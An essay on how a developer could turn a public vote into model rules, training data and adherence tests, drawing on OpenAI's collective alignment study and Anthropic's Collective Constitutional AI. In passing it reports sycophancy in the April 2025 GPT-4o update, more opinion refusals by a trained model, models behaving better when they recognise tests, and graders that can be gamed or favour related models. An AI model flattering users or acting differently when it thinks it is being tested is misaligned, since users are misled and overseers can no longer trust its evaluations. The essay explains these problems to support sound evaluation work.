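It is less clear whether OpenAI has repeated the exercise. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was investing in collective alignment and similar ways of gathering public feedback, but it did not describe a new round. The latest entry on the Spec in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) covers an 18 August update that clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about the model's capabilities and limits. The entry doesn't mention public input, political persuasion or erotica. OpenAI could have run a second study without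 mentioning it in either document.

### Why the study was not a vote

The participants were survey respondents. OpenAI recruited them, chose the prompts and did not promise to adopt whatever most of them preferred. Most importantly, they never chose between rules. A participant who ranked an explicit answer to the Santorini request first was judging that answer, but OpenAI's staff later treated the ranking as evidence for a rule about erotica in general.

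This has advantages over a vote for learning what people want. People can judge four concrete answers more easily than a paragraph of policy, and their explanations show why they disagree. A survey can also cover hundreds of situations instead of the few that fit on a ballot. But because participants judged the answers in isolation, they did not have to weigh one aim against another. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which people assessed without having to consider children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on the model.

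The study also focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI recognises that their disagreements matter too, because they show where no single default would satisfy everyone. In a study of this kind, a view held by a 40% minority can be left out before anyone drafts a rule, whereas a published vote count would still show it.

The most serious weakness is that OpenAI did not put its final proposals back to the participants. The company admits that its interpretation may differ from what they meant, and that the only sure test would be to ask people directly about a proposed change and its effects. At $20 an hour, asking 1,000 people for ten minutes each would have cost only about $3,300. OpenAI also worries that the public will not see a largely automated process as legitimate. Asking participants might have eased that worry, because they could have rejected a rule that a machine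 had inferred from their answers.

### A rule for option B

A developer that has held a vote can avoid most of this guesswork because the voters chose option B themselves. It still has to expand four words into a rule, and OpenAI offers a useful standard for that. A reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. For Assistant 5, a first draft might look like this.

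**Comments on drafts**

"When a user shares their own draft without saying what feedback they want, praise something specific in it, then use at most three sentences to criticise the one or two problems that matter most for the draft's purpose. If there are other serious problems, say so and offer to go through them."

In the chat app, this rule applies to any writing the user can still change. Users can replace the rule by asking for something else, and businesses can replace it in their own products.

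"Exceptions:

- If the user asks only for a particular task, such as a translation or a spelling check, do the task without reviewing the draft.
- If the draft contains a mistake that could injure someone or cost the user a lot of money, explain the mistake fully, even if this takes more than three sentences.
- If the draft suggests that the user may be in danger, follow the rules on self-harm instead.

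"Do not invent praise. If the draft has few strengths, recognise what the user was trying to do."

Very little of this rule comes from the ballot. Voters asked for praise and brief criticism when the user has not asked for any. The drafter chose the three-sentence limit, and another drafter might have chosen one sentence or six. If voters saw sample answers before they chose, the limit should be based on those samples. Otherwise, the developer should publish the limit as its own decision.

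The proposed rule for drafts also requires users to ask if they want to replace it, so that the assistant doesn't infer this from their tone. In the Model Spec, users can override some defaults only with an explicit instruction, while hints in the conversation or in the user's history are enough to override others, which OpenAI calls guidelines. If the rule for drafts were a guideline, the assistant could decide from a cheerful message that the user wanted only praise. Everyone who sounded pleased with their work would then get option A instead of option B.

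Voters may not have noticed that a rule always requiring praise will sometimes require the model to lie. The ban on invented praise resolves this conflict. OpenAI deals with a similar conflict in the Model Spec by telling the assistant to be polite but to avoid white lies that amount to flattery and work against the user's interests.

Every exception needs the same scrutiny. Most supporters of B would probably accept the three above. A fourth might read "unless criticism could discourage the user". Almost any criticism could discourage somebody, so raters who followed this exception would reward praise and little else. The result would be A, even though 60 of the 100 voters preferred B to A.

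### Two borderline cases

Examples help most where the rule is hard to apply. In the Model Spec, OpenAI usually gives both a good and a bad response and leaves out details that might distract from the conflict. Two cases would be worth adding to the rule for drafts.

A user pastes in a moving 2,000-word eulogy and writes, "I'm reading this at my father's funeral tomorrow." It would take about 15 minutes to read aloud. A good answer picks out a memory that works well and mentions the length in one sentence, because the user can still shorten the text and might be glad to know. An answer breaks the rule if it criticises the prose style, which is not what matters most the night before a funeral, or if it offers no criticism at all.

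Some voters would be appalled by any criticism in this case, and they might be right. The ballot mentioned cover letters and short stories, so people may not have been thinking about grief when they chose B. The person drafting the rule could reasonably make an exception for funerals. The developer should publish the decision either way, so that voters can object before training starts.

**The nurse's cover letter.** A user shares a cover letter for a nursing job. It never mentions the nursing licence that the job requires, and it has seven smaller faults. A good answer praises a specific passage, warns that the applicant could miss out on an interview by leaving out the licence, and offers to go through the smaller faults. Listing all eight faults would be option C. Mentioning only a misplaced comma would keep to the three-sentence limit, but the user would think the letter was ready to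 send.

### Two faithful readings

Even with these examples, two people who both follow the rule carefully can still teach a model different behaviour. Suppose the developer hires a retired editor and a primary school teacher to write example answers for training. Both receive the same short story, in which two sisters argue in a kitchen and one of them, Ruth, leaves home for no clear reason.

The editor writes: "The argument in the kitchen is convincing because neither sister admits what she wants. The ending doesn't work, because nothing in the story explains why Ruth leaves. Give her a reason before the last page."

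The teacher writes: "The argument in the kitchen feels real, and I cared about both sisters. You could perhaps add a small hint about why Ruth leaves."

Both answers contain specific praise and criticise the same problem in fewer than three sentences. But the editor's user learns that the story has a serious fault, while the teacher's user learns of an optional improvement that might help. A model trained on a thousand answers like the editor's would be blunt enough to please many supporters of C, and one trained on a thousand like the teacher's would be much closer to A. In either case, the developer could cite the rule and claim to have carried out the vote.

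The word "brief" limits the length of the criticism but not its force, so the developer could add "Make clear how serious each problem is" to the rule. The teacher's "perhaps" would then break the rule if she thought the ending failed. If she sincerely considered the missing reason a small flaw, she would be following the rule but disagreeing with the editor about the story, and no wording of the rule can settle that. The developer can only ask several people to write examples, then compare their work, so that such judgments aren't left to one person.

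Before training, it can look for similar gaps by repeating the fifty-answer check of the ballot's wording, this time with two readers marking each answer as following the rule or breaking it. The sample should contain about as many bad answers as good ones. Two readers who each approve 80% of the answers would agree on 68% of them by chance, compared with 50% if each approves half. Agreement on 46 of the 50 answers, or 92%, is therefore much stronger evidence that the rule is clear when each reader approves only half.

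Two readers who agree on what the rule means could still both misunderstand the voters. The developer should therefore take the draft back to some of the people who voted, which OpenAI did not do. It could pick 200 of them at random, show them the editor's answer and the teacher's answer, and ask which better fits "Praise with brief criticism". Asking which answer fits the option, rather than which one they like, gives supporters of A and C less chance to reargue the vote. With 200 people the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If 70% choose the editor's answer, the developer can print it below the rule as an example of what B requires. A nearly even split would mean that the vote didn't settle how blunt the assistant should be, and the developer would have to make that choice openly or ask the voters again.

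## Training the model on the result

If most of the 200 voters choose the editor's answer, the developer of Assistant 5 has a rule for option B, "Praise with brief criticism", and an example of how blunt the criticism should be. The model's weights are still unchanged. To change them, staff can use a model to apply the rule to thousands of answers, then train on the results. They can also ignore the rule and reward answers that people rate highly. Ratings are quicker to use, but they don't require anyone to specify the resulting behaviour in advance. In April 2025, such ratings probably helped make a ChatGPT update so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it.

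### From a rule to preference data

Anthropic published Constitutional AI, its method for training on written principles, in 2022. For the rule on drafts, it would work roughly as follows.

1. Staff collect prompts in which users share cover letters, stories and other drafts.
2. The model answers each prompt, criticises its own answer by the rule and writes a better one. If its first answer only praised the story about the two sisters, the criticism might be that it ignored Ruth's unexplained departure.
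3. The training program fine-tunes the model on the improved answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of a new set of prompts. A judge, which is also a language model, picks the one that follows the rule better.
5. A reward model learns from the judge's choices, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The judge model makes comparisons that human raters would otherwise make, and it could finish 50,000 of them in hours. Human raters misread a rule in different ways, so some of their mistakes cancel out, but a single judge can make the same mistake 50,000 times. If it reads "at most three sentences" as exactly three, Assistant 5 will learn to write three sentences of criticism even when a letter has no faults. Before training, staff should compare a few hundred of the judge's choices with those of people who know the rule well.

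Anthropic now gives its models more of this work. When it announced Claude's new constitution in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations where the constitution might matter, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. A sentence that the public voted into such a document could therefore affect training at several points, but a model would interpret it at each one.

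### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Constitutional AI to train a model on principles from the American public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* as the first language model, to their knowledge, fine-tuned on collectively sourced public input. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore represented Americans who already knew something about the subject.

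Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. About a quarter of the statements, 275, remained.

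Polis divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares, a measure called group-aware consensus:

GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose group 1 contains 80% of the participants. Statement X has the support of 95% of group 1 and 75% of group 2, so its score is 0.71. Statement Y has 90% and 82%, so it scores 0.74. Overall, 91% of participants agree with X and 88% with Y, but only Y passes the experiment's cut-off of 0.723. The smaller group has as much influence on the score as the larger one, which protects it from being outvoted on every question.

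Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off mainly to match the number of ideas in the constitution that Anthropic had written for Claude, rather than to set a sufficient level of agreement. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This kept the two documents comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail. It also excluded more than half of the statements, since the median score of 0.70 fell below the cut-off. Chance probably decided some of the close cases, because the average statement had at most about 140 votes, or 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. With 85% agreement among 70 people, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

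The number of groups also affects how much support a statement needs. If support is equal across groups, a statement needs about 85% in each of two groups to reach 0.723, but about 92% in each of four. A developer that uses this measure should fix both the grouping method and the cut-off before the vote.

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a judge. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles beside the company's own 58. About half of the concepts overlap, but the public principles focus more on objectivity and accessibility, and more of them describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour.

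Some of the principles would be of little use to any judge, such as the one favouring the answer with "the most good qualities". Others conflict. One favours the most courteous answer, and another favours the one that is most open and honest and answers "without filter". The public had no say in how to resolve such conflicts. Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model, and concede that in practice the trade-offs need much more human input. They also gave every principle equal weight, so one that nearly everybody supported counted no more than one that barely passed.

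### How the public model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the standard constitution. They kept everything else the same, including the pretraining, the human feedback on helpfulness, the settings, the random seeds and the prompts. This is a much better comparison than one between two commercial releases, which usually differ in many ways.

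| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

On the first three measures the models were practically equal, so training on the public's principles did not make the model noticeably less capable. The result for harmlessness is less clear. The standard model led by 22 points on Elo, a chess rating system that converts wins and losses into points. That is a small gap, meaning raters would prefer the standard model's answer about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent in their summary, but report in the results that the gap was barely statistically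 significant. They also label the row "harmfulness" in their table, which would reverse its meaning, but treat the higher score as better in the text.

The bias test consists of questions that can't be answered from the information given. In a typical question, a wheelchair user and a runner might both have applied for a job, and the model is asked which of them was unqualified. A model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype. The public model was less biased in all nine categories. Its improvement on disability was comparatively large, which fits the public principle about accessibility.

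But the public model also refused more often to give opinions. On a test that compares a model's answers with those in US opinion surveys, it was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its refusals. Refusals could also explain part of the improvement in bias, since declining to choose is the right answer to a question that lacks the necessary facts. The experiment had only one model of each kind, so it cannot show how much two models with the same constitution would differ by chance.

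Sample conversations suggest that the principles affected the model's responses as well as its test scores. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. When a user complained about a shopper with too many items in the quick checkout line, the public model suggested giving the shopper the benefit of the doubt, while the standard model declined to judge the shopper. Two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out such differences, so these examples show that the models could behave differently but not how often they did.

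### What reached Claude

The public model was an experiment, and accounts differ on how much of its constitution Claude adopted. The Collective Intelligence Project claimed that Claude adopted all of it, while Ovadya and colleagues counted one clause. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical description of the models released in March 2024, supports Ovadya and colleagues. Most of the principles used for Claude 3 were ones the company had published in May 2023. Anthropic had added one from the public process, which told Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them.

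That principle corresponds to number 14 of the public's 75. Participants had approved it but had not ranked it above the others, so Anthropic decided which principle to use. The experiment's result on disability bias is a plausible reason for the choice. Anthropic also wrote that adding the principle reduced stereotype bias. The experiment cannot establish this, because the public model had 74 other new principles, any of which might have contributed. Comparing Claude 3 with and without the principle would provide much better evidence.

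Still, this is a rare case in which outsiders can trace a sentence from a public process to the principles used to train a commercial model. Participants proposed or approved the sentence, and Anthropic published the wording and said which models it had trained with it. The same information would help outsiders after any vote.

Public votes became much harder to trace in January 2026, when Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models as authors and thank colleagues and external reviewers. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but did not mention a public vote. Because the new constitution is not a list of separate rules, anyone tracing the disability principle would have to look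 for the idea throughout the text.

Anthropic argues that a model which understands the reasons for a rule will cope better with situations the rule's writers did not foresee. This may well be true, but including those reasons makes the document harder to vote on. Voters can approve or reject a sentence about disability more easily than a long explanation of good character, and if they changed one paragraph, the rest might still lead the model to behave as before. A developer could instead hold votes on narrow guidelines that supplement the main document. Anthropic already uses such guidelines for subjects like medical advice.

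*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that the constitution's thoroughness leaves less room for democratic disagreement. The blogger thezvi is more sympathetic in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. He notes that publication lets many readers find mistakes, but also that the document does not say who must approve changes. He would like Anthropic to promise always to consult Amanda Askell, one of the document's two lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus, and to announce any decision to override them. This would make changes easier to trace but give the public no say in them.

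Frazier (2026) proposes giving a role to a People's AI Constitution Council, a group of randomly selected citizens. The proposal is only a sketch, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep control of its constitution. Fortune (2026) reported that the company has worked hard to present Claude as the safer choice for businesses, partly because of its constitutional approach. A developer that markets its model this way may hesitate to let outsiders rewrite the constitution.

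Anthropic still asks people what they want from AI. In the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that it surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and that many hoped for more time outside work. The respondents did not vote on any sentence of the constitution, and a judge could not use an answer such as "more time for my family" to decide which of two replies to prefer.

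### Community Models and answers without retraining

The Collective Intelligence Project's later work, Community Models, applies a community's constitution while the model is answering rather than during training. For each question, the model considers which parts of the constitution are relevant, writes a draft, checks it against the principles and revises it before the user sees it. This resembles the second step of Constitutional AI, but every answer needs extra computing, whereas training is done only once.

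The Collective Intelligence Project tried the system with several partner communities and describes three of them. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English with local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted one that would warn them about ethical problems and suggest local solutions first. The third was the group of people returning from long prison terms.

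All three groups completed their constitutions, but their members made little use of the resulting chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project thinks the main reason is that people mostly use chatbots alone and can tell an ordinary one what they need. It also found that people agreed easily on abstract values such as fairness but had more trouble saying what a model should do differently. It now recommends collective rules for systems that people cannot adjust for themselves, such as a hospital's triage software or a school district's AI tutor.

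These pilots cannot prove this, because a new chatbot can fail for other reasons, such as being less convenient than ChatGPT. The lesson applies only partly to a vote on Assistant 5, which already has users, many of whom will never change its default settings. But the lesson does support asking voters about particular answers instead of general values. A community with access to an open model's weights could also save the drafts and revisions as training examples, then fine-tune the model once, after members had seen whether they liked the revised answers.

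### Rewarding the answers people prefer

A developer can also train a reward model directly on people's choices, without a written rule. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. It works well if raters have similar tastes and occasionally make mistakes. In a vote, however, people often disagree because they want different things. The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answers, so it gives an answer the same score whether the rater wants encouragement or is preparing for a demanding editor.

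If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, ranking the answers by their fitted scores gives the same order as a Borda count, the voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins, and its total wins over all rivals are its Borda count.

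If each of the 100 voters on feedback for drafts compares all three pairs of options, praise only (A) wins 80 comparisons, praise with brief criticism (B) wins 125, and full criticism (C) wins 95. With A's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.61 for B and 0.20 for C.

| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first option | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 60% | 65% |
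| B over C | 65% | 60% |
| C over A | 60% | 55% |

All three predictions are off by 5 points, and adding voters would not correct them, because one set of scores cannot describe three groups with different tastes. The scores still rank the options B, C, A, so training would favour B, which also won head to head.

But a Borda count depends on which other options are available. Adding a fourth option, full criticism with a mark out of ten, put C ahead of B by 195 points to 190 when every voter ranked it just below C. The same could happen in training if the developer's model often wrote answers with marks out of ten and raters kept comparing them with the other answers. The reward model would then score full criticism highest, although 65 of the 100 raters still preferred praise with brief criticism. This would result from which answers the raters happened to see, not from anyone's decision.

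Real training data also breaks the assumption that every pair appears equally often, because raters see whatever answers the current model tends to write. People who rate more answers have more influence, whereas in an election each person can vote only once.

A developer that has already counted a vote should be careful about using the ballots as preference data. That would recount the vote under a different rule from the head-to-head count it promised. If B won, the developer should label answers like B as better in every comparison that the rule covers, not in only 60% or 65% of them. To preserve the minority's view instead, it could give the reward model each rater's group as an input and learn separate scores for each group. Someone would then have to decide how to combine the scores, but that decision would be visible.

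### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows what can happen when user approval feeds quickly into training. In the year after the model's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one new model. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec and pleases users. The weight on each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

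The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said the thumbs data probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

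Changes that are harmless on their own can cause a problem together. Suppose an honest review of a poem earns 1 point more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favor of the flattering review. One change leaves the honest review 0.6 points ahead, but all three put the flattering review 0.2 points ahead, so reinforcement learning makes flattering reviews more common. OpenAI did not give results for each change in the final combination, so it is uncertain how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal.

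The tests before release gave little warning of the model's flattery. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But that trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and a model that has learned to collect thumbs-up ratings will do well in a test that counts them. None of the tests required for release measured flattery specifically, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had approved, and later called this "the wrong call".

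The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt as a temporary measure to reduce the flattery. To remove what the model had learned, they had to restore the previous weights, which they began doing on Monday and which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. It published its collective alignment study that August.

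People may click thumbs-up on a kind of answer they would not vote to make the default. Someone who has just shared a poem may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and click accordingly, but might vote for brief criticism as the default after thinking about a friend who is about to send a weak letter to an employer. These choices are consistent because the click concerns one answer at one moment, and the person clicking has no reason to think about the other 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

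The delay between a vote and the training is useful because it gives staff time to write the rule down, show people examples and notice where it would lead. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came with no written rule, such as "flatter users more", that anybody could have read and rejected.

However, user feedback and other early signals also showed OpenAI within two days that the update had gone wrong, which an annual vote could not have done. A thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong with an answer, so a developer that ignored these ratings would miss many ordinary mistakes. The developer of Assistant 5 could keep using them to find errors but leave them out of the reward when a user shares a draft. Otherwise, training on them would gradually move the model from the winning option B towards option A, which 60 of the 100 voters ranked last.

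### How a voted change gets diluted or spreads

Even without a competing signal, a voted rule can have too little effect because few training comparisons apply it. Suppose the developer adds the rule on drafts to a list of 58 existing principles, and the judge picks one principle at random for each comparison. If drafts appear in 5% of the prompts, only about 85 of 100,000 comparisons will apply the rule to a draft. Assistant 5 might then behave almost exactly like Assistant 4, even though the developer could truthfully say that it had trained on the result.

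Huang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They used the same harmful prompts for both constitutions, and later suggested that prompts suited to the public principles might have worked better. A principle about disability has little effect on a model if few of the prompts involve disabled people. For Assistant 5, the judge should apply the rule on drafts to every prompt that contains a draft. That would produce 5,000 relevant comparisons instead of 85, with the same amount of computing.

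Too much emphasis causes the opposite problem, because training also changes the model's behaviour in situations that voters did not have in mind. In the public model, principles about impartiality seem to have produced fuller answers about the moon landing but more refusals on political opinions. Participants had asked for objectivity, and probably few expected both effects. A model trained on thousands of criticised drafts might likewise criticise a recipe that someone only wanted translated. The developer can reduce this risk by including plenty of examples in which one of the rule's exceptions applies and the right answer contains no review.

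OpenAI's experience suggests that a change that works well alone may behave differently when combined with others. A trial of the rule on drafts in March would therefore be weak evidence of how a model with a new memory feature will behave in June. Later updates can also undo the change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. At that pace, a new version would arrive roughly every ten weeks, each with fresh fine-tuning. If staff leave the examples for option B out of the next round, the behaviour may fade even though nobody decided to abandon it.

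Careful drafting cannot remove these risks. Anthropic warned in January 2026 that Claude's outputs might not always match its constitution, and said that training a model towards the document was still a technical challenge. The published accounts of GPT-4o and Claude 3 also do not isolate the effect of a single rule on a commercial model.

A developer could measure that effect using the design that Huang and colleagues used. The developer would fine-tune the final candidate for Assistant 5 twice, once with the examples and comparisons for option B and once without them, and keep everything else the same. If only the first version gives brief criticism, the voted data caused the change. If both versions have become more flattering, something else in the update is responsible. Training the second version would take days or weeks of extra computing but no new pretraining, and staff could train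 it alongside the first in May, before testing begins in June.

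## Testing the new model against the vote

By early June, the developer of Assistant 5 has trained a model on option B, "Praise with brief criticism", and has about four weeks before release to test how it comments on drafts. The developer needs to learn whether the behaviour changed, whether it changed as much as promised, and whether the vote caused the change. These are separate questions because Assistant 5 might follow option B more often than Assistant 4 but still fall short of the promise, and the improvement might come from newer data that nobody voted on.

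In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan warns that a developer could respond to public input by editing its specification without changing the model's behaviour. A published test comparing the model's behaviour before and after the update would expose this.

### Fixing the test before the vote

A developer that designs the test after seeing the new model can pick whichever measure makes the model look best, so it should start designing the test before voting opens.

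1. Publish a measure and a target. For option B, the measure might be the share of answers to users' drafts that follow the option, and the target 80%.
2. Give an outside auditor a set of test prompts and keep them out of the training data.
3. Run the old model on the prompts and save its answers, since the model may not be available later.
4. Run the new model under the same conditions.
5. Mix the two sets of answers and have people judge them without knowing which model wrote which.
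6. Test other behaviour for unwanted changes.
7. Show some of the new model's answers to people who voted.

Nobody knows before the vote which option will win, so the developer needs a short marking guide and a target for each option. Once staff have written the full rule, readers can mark Assistant 4's saved answers again under the final wording. Testing Assistant 4 early also helps the developer set a meaningful target. If it already follows B in 52% of its answers, a target of 55% would require almost no change.

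The prompts in step 2 are a held-out test. If they end up in the training data, Assistant 5 may learn good answers to those 400 drafts but behave as before on everyone else's. OpenAI published its first prompts for testing adherence to the Model Spec in February 2025, which lets others examine them but also makes them more likely to appear in later training data. The auditor could publish the prompts after the test and write new ones for the next model.

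Staff should choose prompts by their content, regardless of how the old model answered them. Suppose Assistant 4 follows B on half of all drafts, roughly at random, and staff keep only the prompts on which it failed. Assistant 4 then scores 0%, while an identical model answering the same prompts afresh would score about 50%. Anthropic reported a milder case in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's testing. An older model's rate of invented content looked high in one test because staff had selected prompts on which that model tended to invent things.

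### From 52% to 61%

Suppose Assistant 4 follows option B on 208 of 400 held-out prompts, or 52%, and Assistant 5 does so on 244 of another 400, or 61%. The gain is 9 percentage points. Its margin of error combines the uncertainty in both scores.

1. 0.52 × 0.48 / 400 = 0.000624
2. 0.61 × 0.39 / 400 = 0.000595
3. √(0.000624 + 0.000595) = 0.0349
4. 1.96 × 0.0349 = 0.068, or about 7 points

The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from about 2 to 16 points. It excludes zero, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer can reasonably say that the behaviour changed. The interval is too wide for the developer to say with much confidence how large the change was.

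The developer has still missed its target. Assistant 5 needed to give 320 answers that followed the option and gave 244. Its score has a margin of error of about 5 points, which puts the true rate between 56% and 66%. The developer could truthfully announce "significantly more honest feedback on your writing", even though the score rose by 9 points instead of the promised 28.

Running both models on the same 400 prompts would measure the gain more precisely. Suppose both follow B on 190 prompts, only Assistant 4 does on 18, and only Assistant 5 does on 54. The scores are again 52% and 61%, but the interval for the gain narrows to between 5 and 13 points, because a difficult draft now counts against both models. Collecting ten answers to each of 40 prompts helps less, because those 400 answers cover only 40 drafts.

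The announcement should also state how near misses will be treated. A model whose true rate is exactly 80% would score below 320 out of 400 almost half the time. The simplest rule is to require 320 anyway and leave the developer to aim for a true rate above 80%. A model with a true rate of 84% would pass about 99 times in 100.

### Human readers and automated graders

Readers who know which answers came from the new model may see the improvement they expect, so the grading should be blind. Having two readers spend three minutes each on every one of the 800 answers would take 80 hours and cost $4,000 at $50 an hour. That is cheap for one voted rule, but a developer that tests hundreds of rules on every new version will want a model to do the grading.

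A grader that makes the same mistakes with both models can understate a real change. Suppose it passes 95% of the answers that follow the rule and 30% of those that break it. It would score Assistant 4 at 64% and Assistant 5 at 70%. Both scores would be too high, and the measured gain would be 6 points instead of the true 9.

Mistakes that favour the new model are more dangerous. For example, Assistant 5 might not have improved at all but have learned to introduce compliments with the words "One small suggestion". If this raises the share of bad answers that the grader passes from 30% to 50%, the grader will report 73%, although the model still follows the rule only 52% of the time. Such a failure is quite likely if the grader is the same model that judged answers during training, because training rewarded Assistant 5 for whatever that judge approved. The developer should use a different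 grader and have people mark a few hundred randomly chosen answers from each version, to measure the grader's mistakes separately for each.

Anthropic often has Claude models review other Claude models, so it also tested whether they favour work labelled as Claude's. It gave graders records of an AI agent at work, some of which included misconduct such as misleading the user. A small Claude model had produced all the records, but Anthropic told the graders that each came from either Claude or another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when told it was judging Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and an early version of Mythos Preview by less than 0.1. These small differences are reassuring about favouritism towards a name, but they don't rule out blind spots that related models share, which could affect a grader's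 scores even if it didn't know whose work it was judging.

### A system prompt that passes for training

The developer could also raise its score quickly by adding a line to the chat app's system prompt, such as "When a user shares a draft, include one brief criticism." To separate the effect of this line from the effect of training, the developer can test the old and new weights, each with and without the line. The percentages here are invented, except for the 52% and 61% from the example.

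| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant 4's weights | 52% | 78% |
| Assistant 5's weights | 61% | 83% |

Tests of the app before and after the release show a rise from 52% to 83%, but the new line alone would have taken Assistant 4 to 78%. Someone who ran only those tests would overestimate how much the training helped.

Whether this breaks the promise depends on what the developer promised. If it said that the chat app would follow B in 80% of cases, the instruction is a legitimate way to keep that promise. If it promised to train the model to do so, Assistant 5 fails, since it follows B in only 61% of cases without the instruction.

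Developers use system prompts in this way. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that updates to claude.ai's system prompt had largely dealt with some child safety problems, and that it was working on them in training for future releases. Anthropic was right not to wait for that training, and it stated plainly which kind of fix it had made. Chan gives a much more harmful example of how strongly system prompts affect a model. In July 2025 an unauthorised change to the system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments.

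A published system prompt helps only if outsiders can tell that it is the one in use. Chan suggests hardware-signed attestation, in which a chip in the developer's servers signs a statement that the live prompt matches the published one, though this may slow the service. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec describes only the model, while users interact with a system that also includes memory and custom instructions. These can also affect test results, so testers should use fresh accounts with both switched off.

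### Unwanted changes and the voters' judgment

Training a model to criticise drafts may also make it more discouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 flattered much less than Sonnet 4.6 and adhered better to the constitution, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The developer should test Assistant 5 for this, and also test it on translations, spelling checks and ordinary questions in which nobody wants a review. If the developer runs 40 such tests at the 95% level, about two will show a change by chance. It should repeat any worrying test on new prompts before acting.

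A model may also behave better when it recognises an artificial conversation as a test, which would inflate its score. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal workings appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though the effect on its behaviour was modest so far. As a partial remedy, before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used conversations broadly representative of recent ChatGPT traffic, with identifying details removed, to estimate how often the new model would behave in ways that matter for safety. The developer of Assistant 5 could do the same with drafts that users had agreed to share. It should include some from late in long conversations because, according to Chan, very long use can weaken a model's safeguards and tests often miss this.

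Finally, the developer can repeat its earlier check with 200 voters, this time using Assistant 5's answers. These should include both answers the readers passed and answers they failed. If voters reject a quarter of the passed answers, the rule is too loose, and a score of 80% would not mean that the developer had done what people voted for. If they accept many of the failed ones, the rule is too strict, and 61% may understate how closely Assistant 5 follows the vote.

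### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure adherence

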